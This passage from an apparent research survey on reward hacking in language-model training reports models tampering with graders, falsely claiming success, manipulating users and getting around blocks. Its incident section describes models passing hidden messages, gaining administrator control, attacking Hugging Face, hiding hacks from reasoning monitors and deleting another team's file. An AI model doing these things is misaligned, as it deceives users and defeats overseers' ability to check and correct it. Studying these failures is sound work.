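In the arithmetic puzzle, the policy can rewrite the program that calculates its reward, whereas a policy in a traffic simulator can change the average speed but not how the simulator calculates it. The puzzle's error is causal and unusually free of other kinds of error, because the proxy and true rewards are always equal in attempts that leave both files alone. Selecting among those attempts for a high proxy reward therefore does no harm.

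Two of the exploits resemble Manheim and Garrabrant's school examples. Rewriting a test is like a teacher changing the grades, and reading a solution file is like getting the exam answers in advance. Both are causal, but only the first interferes with the grader. In Thaman's benchmark, skipping required steps accounted for 31% of exploits, leaked information for 24% and tampering for 19%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether leakage or tampering came second. Code that works only for the visible test inputs leaves the grader unchanged and exploits a scope error, because the tests cover only some of the inputs that matter.

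Policies in gridworlds also tamper with their rewards, but they can discover how by trial and error. A language model can read the grader's code and predict what it will accept. In one of Thaman's examples, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out which part of the task the program didn't check, and made up the results. The model had never trained on this grader, so past rewards from it can't explain the choice.

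This is better evidence than the gridworlds provide that a policy can represent its evaluator. It doesn't show that the model already aimed to defeat evaluators, since its earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts. Models that reveal their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, and often presented them as a sensible way to save time. These failures are adversarial only in the sense that the policy manipulates its proxy.

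Planted loopholes are realistic in kind. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 hackable tasks from popular public benchmarks, along with 3,632 recorded exploits by three models. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an attack that its designers discovered only during training. Their verifier used a language model as a judge for part of its checking, and the policy learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the judge approved wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped the attack. Unlike the editable test in the arithmetic puzzle, this flaw was in the judge's behaviour, and the policy exploited it through the content of its outputs.

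### Errors in the hidden check

An answer that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be an ordinary mistake rather than a hack. Khalifa and colleagues used a separate judge on HumanEval for this reason. EleutherAI found that many of the apparent hacks in its training runs were genuine attempts with bugs.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) treat the whole gap between scores on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. They asked coding agents to build 30 large programs, including a database and an operating system. The visible tests checked individual features, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

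The agents sometimes cheated. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But less capable models had larger gaps on average, which we would also expect if many of the failures were honest mistakes. Making features work together is hard and gets harder as programs grow.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies honest mistakes of this kind in training. The study rewarded a small model for passing the original tests of 250 programming problems, about three per problem, and used a larger suite of about 105 tests per problem as the true score. An audit confirmed that only about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger suite were actually wrong. These rewarded failures did not become more common over 400 training steps, and models trained on the original tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind models trained on the larger suite. At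 least at this small scale, training on weak tests did not lead the model to exploit them.

Hidden checks can also miss exploits. In another of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. The hidden recomputation marked the run correct because the answers were right. Only the record of the files o3 had opened revealed the exploit.

The hidden tests may also accept wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked language models to write patches for 49 real software bugs that would pass the tests without fixing the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the bugs and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, if any passing patch that behaved differently from the official fix counts as a success. Some of those differences may be harmless. Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input mentioned in the bug report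 for only 21.8% of the bugs.

Rajan also examined solutions that had entered a coding model's training data because they passed the tests. A language model judged 6.9% of 873 solutions to be wrong. A testbed that used tests like these as its hidden check would count those wrong solutions as true successes. Stronger policies would probably find more wrong solutions that pass, as the two Claude attackers did, so the true reward would become less reliable as the policy improved.

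Khalifa and colleagues note that their puzzle covers only open tampering in a single response, not exploits that a model spreads over a long series of actions or hides from inspection. Most work outside mathematics and programming also cannot be checked so easily.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, extend exact scoring to explanations. A program decides whether to allow or block an action, and a model must cite the features of the situation that determined the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers can compute exactly which features matter. One proxy checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three would have been enough. The proxy reward reached 0.94, while the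 true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true reward instead raised it to about 0.87.

The exact score exposed this policy's failure even though the policy never tampered with its grader. But researchers can calculate such a score only if a program makes the decisions and has few enough inputs to search. Medical advice meets neither condition, so Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on their panel of stronger judges.

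## What is lost when the reward source never reacts to the policy?

A hidden test suite stays the same while a policy trains against it, and so do the true rewards in most testbeds. Pan and colleagues wrote both of their reward formulas before training began. Gao and colleagues kept their gold model fixed and finished training each proxy before optimising a policy against it. Outside testbeds, raters learn their job, users discover what a chatbot will do for them, and developers retrain reward models on a new policy's answers.

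Some changes in a reward source have nothing to do with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift, in which labels change over time, as a common source of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a fixed preference. A rater who gets careless late in a shift would do so whichever policy wrote the answers. By contrast, a policy-responsive source changes because of what the policy does, so training can push it in whatever direction earns more reward.

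| What the policy's behaviour changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | The goal | Developers retrain a reward model on the policy's latest answers |
| The evaluator's judgement | What the evaluator wants | A chatbot claims to have booked a ticket, and the user approves |
| The person's preferences | Possibly nothing | A recommender turns a sceptic into a conspiracy theorist |

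### Retraining the proxy

Suppose reinforcement learning moves a policy a total distance d from its starting point, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Developers could divide that distance into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for the gold score. Each round adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

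so after k rounds the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single proxy gives a gold score of about 0.8 at d = 10, well past its peak. Four rounds of retraining would add 0.4 × 10 × log 4, or about 5.5. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't recover the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional error.

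Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would multiply the best possible gold score by k, without limit. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula should fail over very short distances. They left testing this to later work.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A fixed 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. The researchers then trained a policy on that proxy for 6,000 steps. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

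| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new proxy | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest proxy, a combination of all the proxies' scores, or a proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies |
| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend | The original policy was most reliable |

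In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point under all three ways of choosing labels, as long as the policy restarted from the original. Some of the benefit came from having more labels, but fresh labels also helped, since proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs did much better than the first proxy. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four under every setup tested. With proxies of 160 million parameters, combining the scores of all the proxies worked nearly as well as using all the labels.

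Continuing from the latest policy, the option closest to Gao and colleagues' formula, did worst. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, because the policy had already overoptimised earlier proxies and did not recover. This isn't a clean test of the formula, because its benefit depends on keeping each round short, and Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same 6,000 steps.

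Developers can also update the proxy during a run. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems using rewards from a learned verifier. At each step they updated the verifier on pairs of answers, one accepted by a rule-based checker and the other a corrupted version of it. A one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38.5% on five benchmarks before training. Training with a frozen verifier reduced this to 24.8%, while training with the updated one raised it to 42.7%. The updated verifier's accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7%, so it became harder to exploit without becoming noticeably better at judging ordinary answers.

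Rewarding the model with the rule-based checker alone gave 42.2%, so the fixed checker may account for most of the result. Few tasks have such a checker, and Baldo and colleagues had to rely on a language model to update their penalties. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. A fixed gold model would not reveal a blind spot that it shares, and retraining toward it does not correct evaluator error.

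### Influencing the evaluator

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main policy was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through safety training. In one task, it tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

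In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The experimenters designed the task so that users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The policy learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it lets the policy change the state of mind that produces the rating.

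A policy can learn to encourage harmful plans even if few users are susceptible. In a task modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made as few as 2% of users likely to reward this. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. To see why training favours this, suppose susceptible users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone then averages 0.98, encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, and targeting averages 1. The gain from targeting is small, but nothing in the reward offsets it, and a check on randomly chosen users would find harm in only one conversation in 50.

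Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

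The simulated users react within a conversation but carry nothing over to the next one. A real traveller who found out at the airport that there was no ticket would trust the chatbot less next time. Training covered one or two exchanges per conversation because optimising over as many as ten was unstable. Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

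El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended the idea to audiences. They trained two models on the choices of 20 simulated people reading sales pitches, campaign messages or news posts. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Some of the percentage increases sound larger than they are. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In a check with real people, participants chose the trained model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what works on simulated buyers works on people. But the simulated buyers don't learn either. They never receive the product, so they can't penalize the seller later for a misleading pitch.

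People carry effects from one decision to the next. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 participants, found that manipulative framing changed their behaviour and that they recovered most slowly after appeals to authority. A simulated user without memory can't reproduce this slow recovery.

### When the person changes

The traveller still wants a ticket, so we can say that the chatbot failed. Failure is harder to judge when the policy changes what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover this case. It adds a cognitive state, θ, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each θ its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. A policy influences the person if θ develops differently from how it would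 have under a policy that does nothing.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Over three steps, the ratings he gives at the time add up to

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximises his ratings over three or more steps will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that adding up ratings over a long enough period rewards influence if a person's long-run average rating after the influence is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

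They compare eight candidates for the true reward. The middle column gives the best policy for Bob if he starts as a sceptic and there are at least three steps.

| Which standards count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His standards at each moment | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His standards at the end | Convert him | Ignores all earlier objections |
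| His standards at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| His standards at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | May permit almost nothing |
| His standards at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
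| One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| All of them, which must each prefer the result to inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to judging by the standards a person holds at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Relying on the person's initial standards isn't safe either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

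We can't tell from the numbers alone which candidate is right. If the same numbers described a reluctant pupil who comes to love reading, the influence would look like good teaching. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that a system can satisfy expressed preferences either by respecting people or by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same difficulty in personalised assistants, which take a user's current preferences as their target. A testbed could compute all eight scores for Bob exactly, but the experimenters would still be making a moral judgement if they called one of them the true reward.

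### Why a strict adversary needs an opponent that responds

The booking chatbot's behaviour is adversarial in the sense that it manipulates its evaluator. Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter sense requires an agent to have its own goal and exploit the regulator's proxy. Each party then has a reason to respond to the other. A regulator who notices the exploitation can change the proxy, and an agent who expects this can adjust its behaviour beforehand. If the proxy is a fixed formula, the regulator cannot respond, so the agent has no changes to anticipate and only has to find the highest score.

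Suppose a policy answers 100 prompts per round, and an exploit adds one point each time the policy uses it. After each round, the developers remove any exploit they find that the policy used more than five times in that round. Over 30 rounds, a policy that always uses the exploit gains 100 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a policy that uses it five times per round gains 150. If the reward were a fixed formula, constant use would gain 3,000 points, and using the exploit less often would always lower the total.

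Training that counts only the reward within a single round would not teach a policy to hold back from using an exploit. A policy that held back would have to value what happens after the developers retrain the proxy, which suggests a goal beyond the current reward. A testbed with a fixed reward formula could not reveal such a goal, because policies with and without it would use the exploit at every opportunity.

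A user can also be the agent with its own goal. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false information to everyone else. The attack depends on developers retraining the model on user feedback, so an experiment with fixed labels would exclude it.

One objection is that a policy can strategically exploit an evaluator that never responds to it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, exploited a fixed checking program after reading its code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy to search a frozen reward model for weaknesses while a second model learned to detect the exploits. A policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. Tests with static evaluators can therefore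 show that a policy is able to model and exploit its evaluator, and that the habit spreads to behavior that was not rewarded.

If we know exactly how an evaluator will respond, we can include those responses in a formula that scores the whole history of the interaction. The limitation therefore applies mainly to formulas that score each answer separately, as those in most testbeds do. But even a formula that scores the whole history includes only responses specified in advance, while real developers can invent new countermeasures.

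### What a responsive testbed would need

A useful starting point comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which studies models whose predictions change what they predict. A video site predicts how long people will watch each video, then displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. The average watch time is

α × quality + β × prediction,

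where β measures how strongly viewers respond to the model. The site retrains on the new watch times, with a penalty of δ times the square of each prediction. The next prediction is therefore

(α × quality + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, so the model has far more influence than quality does. A good video has quality 1 and a bad one has quality 0, but the site starts with these values swapped.

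| Round of retraining | Good video, δ = 1 | Bad video, δ = 1 | Good video, δ = 0 | Bad video, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 2.64 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 22.7 | 57.7 |

With the penalty, the initial mistake fades and the good video overtakes the bad one, whereas without it the mistake grows in every round. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty has this effect however strong the influence is, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Researchers can also recover β from two rounds of retraining, but only if viewers' responses follow the same rule throughout.

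Hardt's site predicts watch time and has no policy that searches for exploits. But the model includes a stated rule for how people respond and a fixed quality that the system can't alter, and a responsive testbed needs both. The fixed quality matters because a system can stabilize without succeeding. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a policy can be the best one for the environment it has created and still be worse than another policy that would have created a different environment.

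The booking task could be adapted so that the true reward is the number of valid tickets in the booking system, which no conversation can change, and simulated users remember earlier bookings and follow a stated learning rule. Suppose a claim of success earns an approval rating equal to the user's trust, which starts at 1 and halves each time a claimed booking turns out not to exist, while an honest report of an error always earns 0.5. If every booking fails, three lies earn 1.75 in total and three honest reports earn 1.5. After four bookings the honest policy is ahead, by 2 to 1.875, but a policy trained on one conversation at a time would still learn to lie.

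Experimenters could then turn off the learning rule, delay when users discover the truth, or train the policy over longer periods, and see which change affects the number of valid tickets. They would need to base the rule on measurements of how people lose and regain trust, since otherwise the policy might learn to exploit a quirk of the simulation. Policies that change what people want have no equivalent of the booking system. For these, experimenters could report several of Carroll and colleagues' scores side by side, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of score.

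## Which proxy errors appear in real training?

When developers train a model for release, they have no true reward to compare the proxy with. They learn of proxy errors from users' complaints, from employees who try the model or from software that reads its reasoning, and then have to work out which reward caused them. They seldom publish what they find, but OpenAI has done so twice in some detail.

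### Goblins and flattery

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked to include the word in the check, and OpenAI found that its use had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

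"Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher.

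OpenAI doesn't report how much higher those scores were. The comparison also can't prove that the words themselves earned the reward, because playful answers may mention goblins more often and score well for other reasons. In either case, training would make goblin mentions more common, as it did with the planted features in CHERRL that accompanied good answers.

The habit also spread to answers that this reward never scored. As mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning and the next model picks up the habit from them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

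This looks like a causal error in a reward for style. Mentioning a goblin in an answer raises the score without making the answer more useful, or even much more playful. The error is also partly extremal, since one mention is harmless but constant mentions are annoying. The counselling policy that opened most of its replies with "Okay" failed in much the same way.

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

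Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some invented numbers show how such changes can do harm in combination. Suppose the total reward is

main reward + w × user rating,

and an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. Flattery wins if 0.4w is more than 0.2, which means w above 0.5. If w starts at 0.4 and two separate changes each add 0.08, neither change alone makes flattery the better strategy, but both together do.

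Evaluator error and misweighting both contributed, because users supplied the flawed ratings and OpenAI chose how much they counted. Ratings are usually informative, since a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. The mechanism is causal to the extent that flattery wins approval without helping the user. OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. That is a scope error, because a rating records a user's reaction to one answer, not what happens to the user afterwards.

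The checks before release had the same flaw. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The users liked the model, but the test couldn't reveal that their approval was the problem because it relied on that approval. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

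OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published an experiment that repeats the training without the user ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### Graders that models got around

Most of the other documented cases involve tests for code. Rogero (2026) surveys them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The survey quotes model reasoning that Baker and colleagues (2025) recorded during training at OpenAI. One model's reasoning included a plan to "circumvent verify to always return true", so that a checking function would accept anything. Another model's reasoning described tests that only ran the main program with an empty input and checked whether it reported success, and settled on reporting success whenever the input was empty.

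The first plan tampers with the grader, as does rewriting the tests in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. The second exploits a scope error, because the tests never checked what the program did with real input.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied coding environments that Anthropic had used in production training. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it in these environments, where it learned to cheat. Their experiment shows that real training environments contained exploitable graders, but not how often a model would find the exploits without help. Rogero recounts that the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

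Developers also have trouble closing loopholes they know about. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain uses of GitHub to stop its coding agents from looking up answers there, but the agents tried other commands that got around the block. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, their policies also moved on to another. Ordinary reinforcement could explain both cases.

In the most serious case in the survey, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal system for managing software for more than two months in 2026. They used it first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then removed the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face,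 a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently looking for a way to cheat on their assigned tests.

Rogero concludes that OpenAI's training reinforced this cooperation in finding exploits. That is likely if the exploits raised scores, though the survey doesn't show how much reward any one step earned. A score that counts only correct answers has a scope error because it leaves out how the models got them.

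### A penalty on the wrong text

In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant to discourage reward hacking, had accidentally been applied to a model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

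Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

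The 61% does not measure a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks. If the model hacked 100 times at the start and the number of hacks rose by 26% along with those features, it would hack 126 times by the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. The model may simply have used fewer telltale words when it discussed hacks. A monitor that searched for those words would have shown a large improvement.

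This is almost a textbook case of causal Goodhart. Hacking leads a model to write about hacking, so the writing is informative until training optimises it directly. The penalty changed the writing and left the incentive to hack in place. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, and in the Gemini run a developer did this by mistake.

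The table classifies these cases by who or what supplied the flawed reward. The mechanism listed for each case is an interpretation, since none of the developers uses Manheim and Garrabrant's categories.

| Case | Source of the flawed reward | Error | Goodhart mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward for the Nerdy style | Favours answers with creatures | Causal, partly extremal |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Users' ratings, at a weight OpenAI chose | Treats approval as help | Causal |
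| OpenAI's coding tasks | Test programs | Can be bypassed, or check too little | Causal, or extremal where the tests check too little |
| Anthropic's coding environments | Test programs | Accept solutions that cheat | Causal |
| Qwen's coding agents | Task success | Gives full credit for answers looked up | Causal |
| Gemini's reasoning | A misapplied penalty | Penalises talk of hacking | Causal |

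Causal errors fill the table partly because they are easier to recognise. A developer can point to a goblin or an altered test that raised the reward without helping. Regressional error gives the developer no specific feature to point to, since it makes every high-scoring answer slightly worse than its score indicates.

### How often do released models cheat?

Most published rates come from tests of finished models, not from training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported some of the earliest in June 2025. In one comparison that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts, both under the original prompt and when asked not to cheat. It hacked in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 70% under each of two other prompts, one of which said that the work would help Alzheimer's research. All the percentages are multiples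 of five, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts. The differences between prompts could then be due to chance, but hacking clearly remained common under every prompt.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) found that, on the tasks that take people longest, the model had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. Cheating turns failures into apparent successes, so its share of apparent successes can be larger than its share of all runs.

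In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the comparison used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

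| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's longest tasks | Apparent successes that involved cheating | At least 16% |
| Recreating a program without its source code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts that included an effort to hack | About 80% |
| Fixing software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successes that retrieved a known fix | 63% |
| Real coding sessions with users | Sessions with severe overselling or evasion of monitoring | Nearly 2% |
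| Gray Swan's scenarios | Runs with reward hacking | 0.8–62.8%, depending on the model |

The three middle rows come from Rogero's survey. The tests count different things, so the rates can't be averaged into a general figure. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion was careless or worse, but it wasn't an attack on a grader. The bug-fix figure depends on whether the fixes were available to find.

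We also can't tell from these rates which reward was at fault. A model may cheat because a flawed test rewarded cheating during training, because it imitated a model that cheated, or because it is trying to satisfy an impossible request. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models show that a model can undergo heavy reinforcement learning without cheating often on this kind of test, but the rewards used to train those models may still have contained errors.

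### What gets noticed

None of these sources includes a count based on a random sample of the flaws in real training rewards. The largest collection of cases, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents. Of these, 25 involve both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do. METR gathered the incidents from developers' published reports, private reports from companies and its own tests. But it includes only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions, which excludes an agent that writes 10% too much or praises a mediocre essay. The catalogue therefore can't be used to estimate what share of errors are adversarial.

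Even without such a rule, striking failures are more likely to reach the public. Suppose training contains 100 separate reward errors, of which ten lead to dramatic exploits and 90 to small distortions of style or judgement. If developers trace and publish half of the dramatic ones and 2% of the others, the public will see about five dramatic cases and two small ones. Dramatic cases would then make up nearly three quarters of the published cases, but only a tenth of the errors.

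The goblins were a small distortion, but OpenAI could trace them because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count and is funny enough for employees to report. OpenAI notes that no failed evaluation or sudden change in a training measurement had pointed to the problem. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A reward that slightly favoured reassuring advice over accurate advice would not produce a distinctive word to count, so someone would have to suspect the problem first and then judge many answers by hand to find it.

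Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction, because companies may keep their worst incidents private. Some of METR's cases became public only because companies reported them to METR. The record would also omit any policy that successfully hid its cheating. Developers know less about the causes of incidents than about the incidents themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's call for outsiders to establish why such misbehaviour occurs. Until they do, classifying errors by mechanism will often depend on what an agent did rather than on what it was rewarded for.

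### Do adversarial errors dominate?

Rogero's survey describes a progression from accidental exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks, which could suggest that adversarial errors now dominate. Adversarial errors do make up much of the published record for coding agents, if "adversarial" means manipulation, where a policy actively interferes with its proxy or evaluator.

There is also good evidence that recent models reason about how they are graded. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the systems METR tested cheated even though they were aware that this went against users' intentions. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding in two runs and failing in 16. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal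 a task's hidden tests.

Some of this behaviour seems designed to avoid suspicion. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one agent that wrote an exploit that would erase itself after running. Another agent had accidentally seen the correct answer to a question, and widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". A goblin-style habit can't easily explain that choice, because the agent had to predict what a reviewer would find odd.

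OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, have tried to measure directly whether a model aims to please its grader. A model that learns its grader prefers one way of writing a loop may start writing loops that way to please the grader. But as OpenAI explains, it may instead have inferred that users want the same thing, or the training may merely have brought that style to mind. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the user or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. According to Rogero, OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as its training progressed.

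This is stronger evidence than the news-article test of Sheshadri and colleagues, because a model whose only aim was to be helpful should side with the user. It suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. It is less clear whether such a policy is adversarial in the narrow sense. Its aim came from the training reward, so it resembles the cobra breeders, who wanted the bounty, more than an agent that behaves well to reach a goal of its own. But it would carry that aim into new tasks, where it could look for flaws in graders that had never rewarded it for doing so.

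Other cases that look deceptive may involve no plan to deceive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that a model's reasoning before a false report of its work often contains no sign of such a plan, only a remark that it will now summarise what it did. Models that cheat more on long tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about a software tool that doesn't exist. According to the post, this is weak evidence for a general habit of bluffing, since the developers' priorities could explain both. A reward that doesn't distinguish plausible answers from true ones would be enough to produce such a habit, and that is an ordinary error in a learned reward or a judge.

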